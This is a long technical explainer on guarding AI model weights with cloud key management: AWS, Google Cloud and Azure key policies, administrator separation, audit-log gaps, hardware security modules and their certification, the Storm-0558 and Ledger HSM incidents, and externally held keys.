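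The AWS console makes this mistake easy. When a key administrator adds an outside account as a key user, the console takes the account number and writes policy statements that admit the entire account and let it create grants through AWS services. To admit only one role, the administrator has to edit the policy text directly. AWS acknowledges that naming roles takes more work, because every new role requires a change in both accounts.

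If an attacker controls the weights account, letting one role in that account use the key is no safer than letting the whole account use it. Suppose the key policy lets a role called `weights-backup` decrypt, and a backup program in the account uses that role. The attacker cannot give the permission to a different role, but they control the trust policy of `weights-backup`, which lists who may take on the role, and can add themselves to it. They can also use the key through any machine in the account that runs under a permitted role, because they administer the machine.

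The most privileged user in the account containing the permitted role can take on that role, so they don't need to modify the key policy to use the key. AWS's blog post *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* overlooks this when it recommends keeping keys in another account, though it correctly notes that such a user cannot modify the key policy.

A key policy can also admit too many callers if it relies on conditions alone. An asterisk in place of a caller means every identity in every AWS account. Adding the organization condition limits access to the organization's accounts, but these include the weights account, so the attacker's roles still meet the condition.

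### Keeping the administrators apart

A developer can avoid all these mistakes and still have the weights stolen if one team administers both accounts. An attacker who tricks a team member into revealing a password can log into the weights account, switch to the key account and change the key policy. The same risk exists if each account has its own team but a single group in the company's sign-on system gives access to both accounts, or if one deployment tool can change policies in both.

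AWS bases its argument for separate teams on the risk of mistakes rather than attacks. If the storage team accidentally lets the wrong people read a bucket, they still cannot decrypt the files, because the key team never gave them permission to use the key. AWS claims in its blog post that a configuration error by only one team will not expose plaintext.

Its author, Paco Hope, demonstrates this with a role that can read and write encrypted files. When he removes the role from the key policy and leaves the other policies unchanged, uploads and downloads fail. When he restores the role, its access returns. The test confirms that AWS checks the key policy separately from the other policies.

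A policy in the post also contains the kind of error the post describes. Hope wants the storage administrators to manage the bucket without seeing its contents, so he gives them every S3 permission and then denies them access to files. But the denial, as printed, lists only the bucket, not the files inside it. S3 checks a request to read a file against the file's name, so the denial does not apply. Only their lack of permission to use the key would stop storage administrators from reading the files.

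For simplicity, Hope's demonstration puts the bucket, the key and all the roles in one account, and assumes an administrator who can create users and roles and manage keys. An attacker who took over the administrator's identity could defeat both checks. At the end, Hope suggests a variation that keeps the keys in a different account, which is the important part for model weights.

The benefit also depends on the teams making their mistakes independently. Suppose each team wrongly admits an outsider in 1 of every 50 policy changes. If the errors are unrelated, they coincide in 1 of 2,500 pairs of changes. But if both teams copy their policies from a shared template, a flaw in the template can make both policies admit an outsider, and the rate rises toward 1 in 50.

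Within the key account, the developer can require two people to approve each change to the key policy. To do this, the developer gives the right to change the policy only to an automated deployment role, which applies changes after a second person has reviewed them. The deployment system enforces the review, so AWS does not need to. Whoever administers that system is in effect a key administrator, so the storage team should not administer it.

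### Who stands above both accounts

If the weights account and the key account belong to the same AWS organization, both are under its management account. When a company creates an account through AWS Organizations, AWS by default adds a role to it that gives the management account full administrator access. The company's single sign-on, if it runs from the management account, can also make people administrators of any account under it. An attacker who takes over the management account can therefore enter the key account and rewrite the key policy.

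The management account can also protect the key. Besides service control policies, which limit the users and roles in an account, it can set resource control policies, which limit what anyone, inside or outside the account, can do to the account's resources. *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a post on the personal blog Barking Iguana, explains the difference. Neither type of policy grants permissions.

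Developers can easily pick the wrong type of policy. A service control policy against decryption, when attached to the key account, stops only people in that account from decrypting. It has no effect on a role in the weights account. A resource control policy on the key account applies to both the people in that account and the role in the weights account.

For the example, the developer could use the two together:

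- A service control policy on the key account denies decryption and the creation of grants to every identity there. A key administrator who adds their own role to the key policy still cannot decrypt with it.
- A resource control policy on the key account denies decryption to every caller except `model-loader`. This repeats the last statement of the key policy in a place that the key administrators cannot edit.

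With both in place, a rogue key administrator would need help from the management account or the serving account to read the weights. The administrator could still stop the replicas from loading by disabling the key.

The developer could also put the key account in an organization of its own, with a separate management account. Breaking into the main organization's management account would then no longer give an intruder control of the key. The intruder could still get the weights if the serving account belongs to the main organization, by taking over `model-loader` there. The developer would also have to secure a second management account, and the limits set in the main organization would no longer cover the key. This is probably too much work for most companies, but a second organization with a handful of administrators is cheap compared with a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars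 to train.

### Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, the developer puts the root key in a separate project and assigns roles on the key itself. The caller's project doesn't need a matching permission. Google's ready-made roles match the statements in the AWS example fairly closely. Cloud KMS Admin lets its holder manage keys but not encrypt or decrypt with them, while CryptoKey Encrypter and CryptoKey Decrypter each allow one of those two operations. As on AWS, an administrator who can change the permissions on a key can give themselves the right to encrypt or decrypt with it.

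Roles on Google Cloud also pass downward. Someone with the Decrypter role on the whole key project can decrypt with every key in it, and a role on the organization applies to every project. The developer therefore has to check the roles granted at the levels above the key as well as on the key itself. A Google service account, the identity a program uses, raises the same problem as `weights-backup` if it is in the weights project, because an administrator there can arrange to act as it.

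Cloud Storage decrypts ordinary reads under its own identity, so the developer can't use roles on the key to let one reader decrypt the weights and block another. To do that, the developer must encrypt the weights client-side and grant the Decrypter role to the replicas' service account and to nobody in the weights project.

Azure Key Vault has two permission systems. With role-based access control, an administrator assigns roles on a vault or on a single key. The older system, access policies, lists in the vault's settings which operations each identity may perform, and each entry covers all the keys in the vault.

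The older system separates administrators less well. Its list is part of the vault's settings, so anyone who may edit those settings can add themselves to it. Azure's general Contributor role, which companies often give to engineers, includes that right. Under role-based access control, Contributors can't add themselves this way because their role doesn't include the right to assign roles. A developer who wants to keep key administration separate should choose role-based access control and not give the storage team the right to assign roles on the vault.

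A vault in another subscription has its own administrators, but if both subscriptions share a tenant, the tenant's most senior administrators can give themselves access to both. Putting the vault in a second tenant avoids this. Azure Storage then reaches the key through an application that the weights tenant registers and the key tenant installs, and the key tenant can end access by removing the application. For ordinary reads, the limit is the same as on Google Cloud.

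### What the key account's log records

When a role in one AWS account uses a key in another, CloudTrail logs the request in both accounts, so the key administrators can see successful uses without help from the storage or serving teams. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* includes the time, the caller and the operation, but not the ciphertext or the plaintext.

Another AWS blog post shows how a key owner can break these entries down by account, key, operation and caller. In its example, several accounts read from and write to a bucket in a central account, which also owns the key. One of the accounts downloads 1,811 files and uploads 749, and the central account's log contains 2,560 matching key requests. The log identifies each caller by an ID made of letters and digits, so the key administrators need a list that matches the IDs to roles.

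In the example, only `model-loader` may decrypt, so the developer can set an alert for any successful decryption by another caller, which would mean that someone has changed the permissions. The alert does not catch a thief who uses stolen credentials for `model-loader`, because those requests carry the expected ID. Changes to the key policy and new grants appear in the same log and should be rare, so the developer can have a person review each one.

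AWS states that when the KMS refuses a request from another account, only the caller's account logs the refusal. If the attacker creates a role in the weights account and tries to read all 2,000 files, the refusals are logged in an account the attacker administers. The key administrators don't see them, and so miss an excellent warning.

The owner of an account that held only keys asked on AWS's forum, *Why does CloudTrail not include AccessDeniedExceptions for KMS actions*. Their customer wanted an alert whenever an unknown user tried to use the keys, but the key account's log showed only successful calls.

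The developer can collect the missing entries by having the management account run one log for the whole organization and store it in an account that neither team administers. An administrator of the weights account cannot switch that log off, but they can change their own account's logs. AWS offers a setting that excludes all KMS events from a log because of their volume. CloudTrail records the change of setting, but it cannot recover the events it missed.

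Even a complete log may arrive too late to stop a theft. According to the blog post about tracking key use, an event can take up to 15 minutes to reach CloudTrail, which can take up to 5 more to write it to storage. If the alert depends on the stored log, a thief copying at 10 gigabits per second may have 1.5 TB, or three quarters of the model, before anyone sees the first entry.

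## Keys in hardware security modules

A key policy controls who may ask the KMS to use a root key. It does not protect a key that someone has copied, because the copy works on any computer and using it leaves no entry in the KMS log. Developers keep root keys in HSMs to prevent this copying. An HSM still decrypts for any caller who has permission, so it does not protect against a bad key policy.

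### What an HSM does with a wrapped key

Once the KMS has checked a caller's permission, it passes the wrapped data key to an HSM. The HSM unwraps it with the root key and returns the plaintext data key, or does the reverse to wrap a new one. The root key stays inside the device throughout. (Some services can release a key to a machine that proves what software it runs, which a later section covers.)

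AWS says its KMS devices are built so that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a plaintext root key. It never writes these keys to disk in plaintext and uses them only in the HSM's volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

The HSM unwraps data keys for any authorized request, even one made with stolen credentials. If a thief steals the credentials of `model-loader`, the serving role in the example, and requests all 2,000 files from S3, the HSM unwraps 2,000 data keys, just as it does when a replica starts. The developer can find the requests in the log and revoke the role's permission, but the thief keeps any weights they have already downloaded.

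A thief with a copy of the root key would be much harder to stop. They could unwrap any data key they had collected, at any time, on their own computer, so removing permissions would have no effect. The developer could re-encrypt the files under a new root key, but the thief could still decrypt the old ciphertext.

This matters most under client-side encryption, where the attacker in the weights account can already copy the encrypted files and would need only the root key to read them. Under server-side encryption, a copied root key is of little use unless the attacker has another way to get the encrypted files.

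The HSM also stops protecting a data key once it returns the key to a caller, even if that key decrypts the whole model. A developer therefore needs both hardware-based encryption and role-based access restrictions, which RAND lists as separate security controls for model weights.

### FIPS 140-3 levels

Buyers often judge an HSM by its level under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for products that perform cryptography. Independent laboratories test the products. According to atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, the certificates come from a program run by the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The standard has four levels:

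- Level 1 requires correctly implemented cryptography, and ordinary software can meet it.
- Level 2 adds physical evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal, and logins based on roles.
- Level 3 requires the device to respond to tampering by erasing its keys, and to identify each operator individually.
- Level 4 adds stronger physical protection, including against attacks that use abnormal voltage or temperature.

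A product's overall level is the lowest level it achieves in any area. For instance, NIST's *Certificate #3009*, for an older AWS KMS device, lists Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security.

AWS KMS is now validated at Level 3 under FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024) describes this as an interim validation that ends on 17 November 2026. A newer version of the HSM was in testing in May 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* (2026). The certificate gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside the HSM. If a developer generates the root key on a laptop and imports it, the HSM cannot protect a copy left on the laptop.

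AWS CloudHSM gives a customer its own HSMs. Its current `hsm2m.medium` model is also at Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. AWS recommends moving to it from `hsm1.medium`, whose FIPS 140-2 certificate went onto the historical list on 4 January 2026.

The published levels for the other two clouds refer to FIPS 140-2, the previous standard. Google Cloud HSM launched in beta with Level 3 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* also gives Level 3, but this edition is for Azure's Chinese cloud and may lag behind the global service. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, vendors without an active certificate cannot make new sales to the US government after 21 September 2026. A developer who needs a current validation should therefore look up the certificate for the exact hardware, because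 an expired certificate can rule out a purchase even though it doesn't make the device weaker.

The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 hardly matters for the attacker in the example, who sends requests over a network and never touches the HSM. Level 3 is more useful against a person in the data center who opens the casing.

### Who runs the device

A developer who creates a root key in AWS KMS is already using an HSM, which AWS runs and many customers share. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) notes that customers cannot access the device directly, so they have no HSM passwords or backups to manage. Their administrators control the key through its key policy.

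With CloudHSM, the customer does much more of this work. According to Tutorials Dojo's *AWS CloudHSM*, the customer manages the HSMs, their users and their keys, while AWS looks after the hardware, backups and network connections. A developer can connect a group of these HSMs, called a cluster, to the KMS as a custom key store. The KMS then creates root keys in the cluster and sends wrap and unwrap requests to it. S3 and the key policy work as before, so a role with permission to decrypt can still read the weights.

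The cluster also has its own logins, including one called `kmsuser` that the KMS uses. An administrator of the cluster can reset that login's password and then use the root keys directly, without being restricted by the key policy or recorded in the KMS log. For a developer worried about the weights account, a custom key store therefore adds a second group of people to guard against and doesn't fix mistakes in the key policy. It makes more sense for a company that must have its own HSMs for legal or contractual reasons.

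Google Cloud HSM comes in shared and single-tenant forms. In the shared form, the developer selects HSM protection when creating a key, and Google runs the hardware and firmware. Encryption Consulting points out that existing programs need no changes because they call the same KMS as before.

Google made the single-tenant form generally available on 17 December 2025, in two US and two European regions, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes*. Each customer gets a cluster of partitions, which are sections of HSMs. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes each partition as cryptographically isolated from others on the same HSM, which suggests that customers may still share a physical device.

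Managing a single-tenant instance requires a quorum, a minimum number of administrators who must approve an operation. Each administrator signs with a private control key created outside Google Cloud. One administrator proposes a change, the required number sign it, and someone carries it out. The proposal expires if this takes more than 24 hours. The customer needs a quorum to disable the instance, which cuts off Google's access, and to renew it, which the customer must do at least every 120 days.

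Google Cloud promotes this arrangement as "full ownership", but the quorum does not approve individual decryptions or new encryption keys. Google's ordinary permission system still controls who may decrypt, so a key administrator can take the Decrypter role without asking the other key holders. A single-tenant HSM also does not change how the Cloud Storage service agent decrypts ordinary reads.

| Service | Who administers the HSM | Who shares it | What the customer can lose |
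|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS | Many customers | The key, by deleting it |
| CloudHSM as a custom key store | The customer manages users and keys, and AWS the hardware | One customer | The key, the cluster or its logins |
| Google Cloud HSM, shared | Google | Many customers | The key, by destroying it |
| Google Cloud HSM, single-tenant | The customer manages the instance, and Google the hardware | One customer per partition | A quorum of control keys, or the instance |
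| Azure Managed HSM | The customer manages roles and keys, and Microsoft the hardware | One customer per partition | The security domain, or a quorum of the keys that decrypt it |

### Local roles in Azure Managed HSM

Azure Managed HSM separates the people who manage the cloud subscription from those who manage the keys. Microsoft owns and runs the HSM adapters, each of which can hold dozens of isolated partitions. The customer decides who can use the keys in its own partitions.

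In Azure, subscription roles cover the HSM as a cloud resource, including its creation, deletion and network settings, while local roles exist only inside the HSM and cover its keys. A subscription Owner does not automatically have any local role. This is stricter than the older access policies in Azure Key Vault.

Microsoft's *Secure your managed HSM* gives an example of how to divide the work. The subscription administrator sets up the security team's initial access. The security team then creates the HSM, generates keys, turns on logging, makes backups and assigns local roles to people and programs.

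A local role can cover every key in the HSM or a single key. For the weights, the security team could give the replicas' identity the Managed HSM Crypto Service Encryption User role on one root key. This role lets the replicas look up the key and use it to wrap and unwrap data keys, but not manage local roles. With client-side encryption, the replicas can then obtain the data keys, but the storage administrators can't.

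Anyone with the local role of Managed HSM Administrator can assign roles alone, including to themselves, without the quorum described below. The developer therefore needs the same precautions as for the AWS key administrators, such as temporary access that a colleague has to approve and an alert for each new role assignment.

### Activation and the 3-of-5 quorum

A new Managed HSM cannot hold keys until it is activated. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart* for the Azure command line, only the administrators named when the HSM was created can activate it. They need three to ten RSA key pairs, each with a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. They send Azure the public keys and specify how many of the private keys will be needed for decryption. Azure returns an encrypted file called the security domain, and the HSM becomes active.

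The security domain contains the credentials and keys needed to rebuild the HSM from a backup. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that the HSM hardware and protected service software generate it together. Microsoft's *Security domain* says that Microsoft cannot recover the security domain, and cannot access the customer's keys without it, so losing it can be disastrous.

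Suppose the developer gives one key pair to each of five people and sets a quorum of three. Azure uses a method called Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can restore it. In simplified form, the secret is the number 11, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 17. The system chooses two random numbers, here 2 and 1, and builds this formula:

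f(x) = 11 + 2x + x<sup>2</sup>

It gives the five people the values for x = 1 to 5, which are 14, 2, 9, 1 and 12. Any three values are enough to determine the formula and therefore the secret. The first three people, for example, can calculate:

3 × 14 − 3 × 2 + 9 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 17

Together, the first two people know only 14 and 2. The third value could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different secret, so they have learned nothing about it. The real system uses far larger numbers and encrypts each person's piece with that person's public key.

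There are ten possible groups of three, so the developer can recover the HSM even if two people are unavailable. A different quorum changes the balance between theft and loss:

| Quorum, out of five keys | Private keys a thief needs | Lost private keys that prevent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

If a thief has a 2 percent chance of getting each private key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three of the five is about 1 in 13,000. But if all five are in the same office safe, the chance is close to that of someone breaking into the safe. The thief also needs the security domain and a backup of the HSM. With all of these, they could restore the root keys to another Managed HSM that they administer.

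Developers can easily lose this protection during setup. The sample commands in Microsoft's *Quickstart* for the Azure portal create three key pairs and save the private keys without passwords. Anyone who runs them as written will have the whole quorum on one computer. For production, Microsoft recommends generating the keys on a computer with no network connection or in an HSM on the company's own premises.

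### What a subscription owner can and cannot do

An attacker who becomes the owner of the subscription that contains the Managed HSM can delete the HSM, change its network settings or stop its logs from reaching the security team. But they can't create a key, unwrap a data key or give themselves a local role, and they can't decrypt the security domain without three of the five private keys.

As on AWS, an owner may still be able to use the root key through a machine in the same subscription if that machine's identity has permission to unwrap keys. The developer should therefore keep machines with that permission out of any subscription that the storage administrators control.

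With server-side encryption, Azure Storage uses its own managed identity to decrypt files for ordinary reads, so local roles do not stop an attacker who owns the subscription that holds the weights from reading the files.

Local roles also depend on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, to identify callers. An administrator who can reset a Managed HSM Administrator's password and other login methods may be able to log in as that person. The separation therefore depends on how well the accounts that hold local roles are protected.

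### The signing key stolen by Storm-0558

An intrusion at Microsoft in 2023 showed how much damage a copied key can do. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign access tokens, which are digital proof that a user has logged in. The group used the key to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

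The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the intrusion preventable. The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, found several failures:

- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but left it active. It rotated these keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage.
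- The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in checking tokens let it open business and government email too.
- Microsoft did not discover the theft itself. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail and reported it.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct its public explanation until March 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the theft happened.

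The Board found that Microsoft had not protected the key material well enough. It recommended storing keys in isolated systems, with dedicated HSMs where feasible. It accepted that traditional HSMs may not be able to handle some workloads, but thought the principle of isolated storage with "minimal key release" still applied.

This is good evidence that a copied key is dangerous, but weaker evidence that an HSM would have prevented the theft. A key that never left an HSM could not have appeared in a crash dump, but nobody has established that the key leaked that way. An intruder inside the signing system could also have asked an HSM to sign tokens, but they would have needed continued access to that system, and Microsoft would have had a better chance of detecting them.

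By September 2024, Microsoft had switched to generating, storing and automatically rotating the signing keys for Entra ID and consumer accounts with Azure Managed HSM, according to its report *Securing our future* (2024). *Securing our future* (2025) reported that Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host is not supposed to be able to read. By November 2025, about 95 percent of the machines that sign for Entra ID were also confidential virtual machines, according to *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. Microsoft evidently did not consider an HSM enough on its own, since it also protected the machines that send it signing requests.

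The intrusion also shows that a thief with a forged token can look like an authorized caller, a risk to model weights that the developer's own HSM cannot remove. The Board did not report any misuse of customers' encryption keys, but it noted that the stolen key could have opened Microsoft cloud applications other than email.

### Ledger's attack on a commercial HSM

HSMs also run software, which can have flaws. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how the security team at Ledger, a cryptocurrency company, extracted every key from an HSM made by a major manufacturer. The team assumed that an attacker had taken over the server containing the HSM but had no password for the HSM itself.

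The HSM model let customers install their own programs, and the researchers used this feature to install tools for examining the device's software. They then sent large numbers of slightly damaged commands to functions that required no login, and found 14 flaws. One let them run their own code on the HSM. They used it to disable the password check, then logged in as administrator and copied the device's storage, along with the key that encrypted its secrets. An attacker who could reach the HSM from its server could exploit this flaw without using the customer-program feature.

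The researchers also found a way to bypass the firmware signature check, which let them install a backdoor that survived updates and made newly generated keys predictable.

The manufacturer, Gemalto, confirmed that the affected model was the SafeNet ProtectServer and released a fix, according to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, noted that the device had FIPS 140-2 Level 3 validation, so a certificate does not guarantee security. It also warned that HSMs already in use could contain similar backdoors, which the update would not remove, but it cited no case of this.

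Entrust, a competitor, soon published a statement to reassure its own customers. In *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, Surdhar (2019) wrote that Entrust's HSMs accept only signed firmware, prevent a return to older versions and run customers' programs in isolation. These measures address the methods Ledger used, but the statement was Entrust's own assessment of its products.

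Ledger said there was little independent research on HSMs because they are expensive and kept in secure locations. One response is to publish more of the design. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) mentions published firmware and drivers for a newer product, Azure Integrated HSM. Outside researchers can examine this code without buying the hardware.

A comparable flaw in a cloud HSM would be easier to exploit if the attacker could send commands directly to the device. AWS KMS customers can't, so an attacker would first have to break into AWS's own systems. A CloudHSM cluster accepts connections from machines in the customer's private network, and an intruder on one of those machines could try malformed commands like Ledger's. A developer who uses CloudHSM should let only the few machines that need it connect to the cluster, and keep the weights account's machines off that network.

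## Keys held outside the cloud provider

The HSMs described so far are in the cloud provider's data centers, even when the customer administers them. A developer can also keep the root key on equipment elsewhere, and the cloud's KMS contacts that equipment whenever it needs to wrap or unwrap a data key. AWS and Google Cloud offer this as a regular service, and Microsoft has offered it as a preview since July 2026.

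Keeping the root key outside the cloud provider lets the developer cut off the provider's access to it. This gives much less protection against an attacker with access to the account that stores the weights, because on Google Cloud and Azure the storage service still decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it.

### Imported keys

Importing a key into the cloud gives the customer much less control than keeping it outside. Microsoft calls moving an outside key into one of Azure's key services "bring your own key". The provider then has a working copy and can use it without contacting the customer. Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management* describes such an import as permanent, whereas an external key never moves into the cloud. Securosys sells HSMs for external keys, but the technical difference is real.

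A developer who imports a key decides how to generate it and can keep a backup. But to stop the provider from using the key, they have to ask the provider to delete its copy, and they can't verify that it has. With an external key, they can cut off the provider's use by unplugging their own machine.

### Reading one weight file through AWS External Key Store

AWS calls its version External Key Store (XKS). According to AWS's *External key stores*, the external key manager can be a physical or virtual HSM or ordinary software, and it can run in the customer's own building, a rented data center or another cloud. The KMS sends every request through a proxy, a program the customer provides, which translates the request into the format the key manager uses.

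Suppose the developer in the example keeps the root key in an HSM in its own building. The key account still contains a KMS key with a key policy, but that key now refers to one in the HSM. A replica reads a weight file as follows:

1. The replica requests the file from S3 under the role `model-loader`.
2. S3 sends the wrapped data key to the KMS on the role's behalf.
3. The KMS checks the key policy, as it would for any other key. If the role may decrypt, the KMS sends the wrapped data key to the proxy, with the ID of the external key and some facts about the caller. It signs the request with a credential that the customer has set up for this purpose.
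4. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules of its own and passes the request to the HSM.
5. The HSM removes one layer of encryption and returns the result to the KMS through the proxy.
6. The KMS removes a second layer and gives the plaintext data key to S3.
7. S3 decrypts the file and sends the plaintext weights to the replica.

If the request to the proxy fails for any reason, S3 cannot decrypt the file.

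A developer who blogs as jeremylem tried this with a software HSM on a Mac. They stored a short text file in S3, encrypted with a key on the Mac, then downloaded it with the usual S3 command. They also ran into a bug in the sample proxy that AWS publishes. The optimized build described a 256-bit AES key as "RSA_0", so the KMS rejected the key. A company that builds its proxy from the sample has to find and fix such bugs itself.

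### Double encryption

The data key has two layers of encryption because AWS and the customer each add one. When S3 needs a data key for a new file, the KMS generates it and encrypts it with key material that never leaves AWS's HSMs. Only then does it send the result to the proxy, and the external key manager encrypts it again:

wrapped data key = E<sub>external</sub>(E<sub>AWS</sub>(data key))

To recover the data key, someone has to remove the outer layer of encryption with the external key, then the inner layer with AWS's key material. Neither AWS nor the customer can do this alone, because AWS doesn't have the external key and the customer doesn't have AWS's key material.

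The external key manager therefore never handles a plaintext data key. A burglar who stole the HSM from the developer's building and managed to extract the external key still couldn't unwrap data keys copied from the weights account. A thief who copied the credential that the KMS uses to sign requests might get the proxy to remove the outer layer of encryption, but the inner layer would remain.

The developer also becomes more dependent on AWS. They can't copy the encrypted files to another cloud and decrypt them there with the external key, because AWS has to remove its own layer first.

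### What the proxy can refuse

Each request to the proxy includes the caller's name, the KMS key, the operation and a request ID, according to AWS's *Control access to your external key store*. Some requests also include the AWS service acting for the caller, or the private network the request came from. The proxy can refuse a request based on any of these details. For example, it could let `model-loader` decrypt only through S3, and let the training team's `weight-uploader` encrypt but not decrypt.

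These rules largely repeat the key policy, but AWS administrators can't edit them. Suppose a key administrator makes the mistake described earlier and names the whole weights account in the key policy. If an attacker then creates a role in that account and tries to read a file, KMS will allow the request, but the proxy will reject it because the role isn't on its list. The same rule would stop an intruder who took over the organization's management account and added a new role to the key policy. To get past the proxy, the intruder would have to assume the `model-loader` role.

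The developer has to add these rules deliberately, because AWS doesn't require a proxy to have its own, and a proxy without them will pass on every correctly signed request. AWS allows customers to host the proxy inside their AWS network, and jeremylem ran theirs on an AWS machine. An administrator of the account containing that machine could probably change the rules or replace the program.

The proxy can't use these facts to limit a role to certain files, because they don't include the encryption context, which contains the file's name. A developer who wants different rules for different models can give each model its own external key.

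Stolen credentials are harder to deal with, because if a thief requests files as `model-loader`, the proxy receives the same role, key, operation and service as it does for a replica. The field identifying the private network might expose the thief, but AWS marks it as optional, so the developer should check that requests arriving through S3 contain it.

The proxy also has to verify that a request comes from AWS. Some proxies used to require a certificate from the KMS in addition to the signature. A change in Chrome's rules for certificate issuers ended this, and since 15 June 2026 proxies that still require the certificate have been unable to communicate with the KMS. The signing credential is now the only proof, so the developer has to protect its copy and should not reuse it elsewhere.

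The customer can log every request that reaches the proxy, and an attacker inside AWS can't switch that log off if the proxy runs elsewhere. But the log doesn't include requests that the KMS refuses before they reach the proxy. The key administrators still have to get records of those requests from the caller's account, as with an ordinary key.

### Google Cloud External Key Manager

Google Cloud's service, Cloud External Key Manager (Cloud EKM), also uses two layers of encryption. Google Cloud explains that Cloud KMS encrypts the data with internal key material, then the external key manager adds its own layer, and that decryption needs both the internal key material and the external key. The customer chooses a key manager from a list of supported partners. Some partners will also run it for the customer, in which case the partner's staff become key administrators.

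Cloud KMS can reach the key manager over the internet or through a private network. An internet connection works with keys that serve several regions, but Google warns that it can be slow or unreliable. A private connection works only with keys in a single region.

The connection also determines how the developer can manage the keys. Manually managed keys work over either connection. The developer creates a key in the external key manager, gives the Google Cloud project access to it, and enters the key's address in Cloud KMS. To rotate the key, the developer has to make the change in both the key manager and Cloud KMS. Coordinated keys need a private connection. Cloud KMS sends requests to create, rotate or destroy them, and the key manager carries out the requests.

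Coordinated keys save work, but they let an administrator in Google Cloud start the destruction of a key held in the developer's own building. The developer can withdraw Google's permission to do this, and Google can't change permissions in the key manager. Manual management is better for keeping the two groups of administrators separate.

Neither option stops the attacker in the weights project, because the Cloud Storage service agent still uses the key for anyone with permission to read the file. Cloud KMS passes the agent's request to the external key manager, and the attacker receives plaintext weights even though neither they nor Google has physical access to the root key.

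Client-side encryption avoids this problem here too, because programs can also call Cloud KMS directly to encrypt and decrypt with an external key.

### Key Access Justifications

Google's Key Access Justifications feature can attach a reason to each request for a key. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, most uses of a key come from automated systems doing what the customer asked. But Google's employees may also start operations that use the key, for example to make backups, resolve a support request, repair corrupted data or investigate abuse.

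The reason arrives as a code, and a policy lists the codes that the customer accepts. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* describes what happens when a customer refuses four of them:

| Reason code | Effect of refusing it |
|---|---|
| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` | The customer's service becomes unavailable |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION` | The customer's service becomes unavailable |
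| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT` | Google's staff can do less on the rare support tickets that require sensitive customer data |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE` | The service is less reliable, and Google is less able to recover from outages |

A sample policy in Google's documentation accepts only the first two codes. This policy would probably suit model weights, since the replicas could still load and the developer would lose only some help from Google.

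The codes don't help against stolen customer credentials, because they distinguish access by the customer from access by Google, and a thief using those credentials counts as the customer. Google's documentation doesn't discuss this case, but the thief's request to read a weight file would presumably carry the code `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS`, like every request from a replica. The developer couldn't refuse that code without taking the model offline.

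The feature is also available only in Assured Workloads, Google's packages for customers with regulatory requirements. In some data sovereignty packages, an external key manager enforces the policy, and Google names Fortanix and Thales as partners that support this. Otherwise Cloud KMS enforces it, so the customer relies on Google to refuse its own requests. Either way, the customer relies on Google for the codes, because Google's systems generate them.

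### Azure's preview

Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a feature that lets Managed HSM forward requests to a proxy in front of an HSM run by the customer or a trusted third party. The preview is available in all public Azure regions, but customers have to ask Microsoft to turn it on. Fortanix (2026), which sells a compatible key manager, still called it a preview in a guide updated on 3 September 2026, and said support begins with Azure Blob Storage, the service that would hold the weight files.

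The customer's side apparently receives less information than on AWS. Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)*, a guide to another compatible product, shows a sample status request that contains a request ID, an ID for matching log entries and the name of the HSM pool. The request doesn't identify the person or program reading the data. In Eviden's product, the customer gives permission to the Managed HSM as a whole, which identifies itself with a certificate.

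An attacker who can read files in the weights subscription gets plaintext, just as they would if the key were inside Azure. The preview's stated purpose is encryption by Azure's own services, so a developer who wants client-side encryption should not count on it yet.

Neither Microsoft nor Eviden mentions an inner layer of encryption like those on AWS and Google Cloud. Eviden describes the unwrap request only as decrypting a wrapped data key. If there is no inner layer, the customer's key manager handles the data key in plaintext, and a thief who copied the external key could unwrap any wrapped data keys they had collected. The interface is at version 0.1, so Microsoft could change the design.

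Microsoft recommends its external key preview only to customers whose regulations or contracts require a key outside the provider's buildings. It says the feature is "not increasing baseline security" and that an ordinary Managed HSM is the stronger choice for everyone else. Since Microsoft sells both, the only obvious reason for it to discourage customers from using external keys is that it expects problems with them.

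### Protection against the provider

Sellers of external keys often promise protection from the cloud provider itself. Lance and Chuvakin (2021) make three such claims in *Protecting data with Google Cloud External Key Manager*, a white paper published by Google. They say that because the provider doesn't have the keys, it cannot disclose them by misconfiguring its access settings, a rogue employee can never get them, and the provider cannot comply with a demand to surrender them. Chuvakin worked for Google and Lance for a security consultancy.

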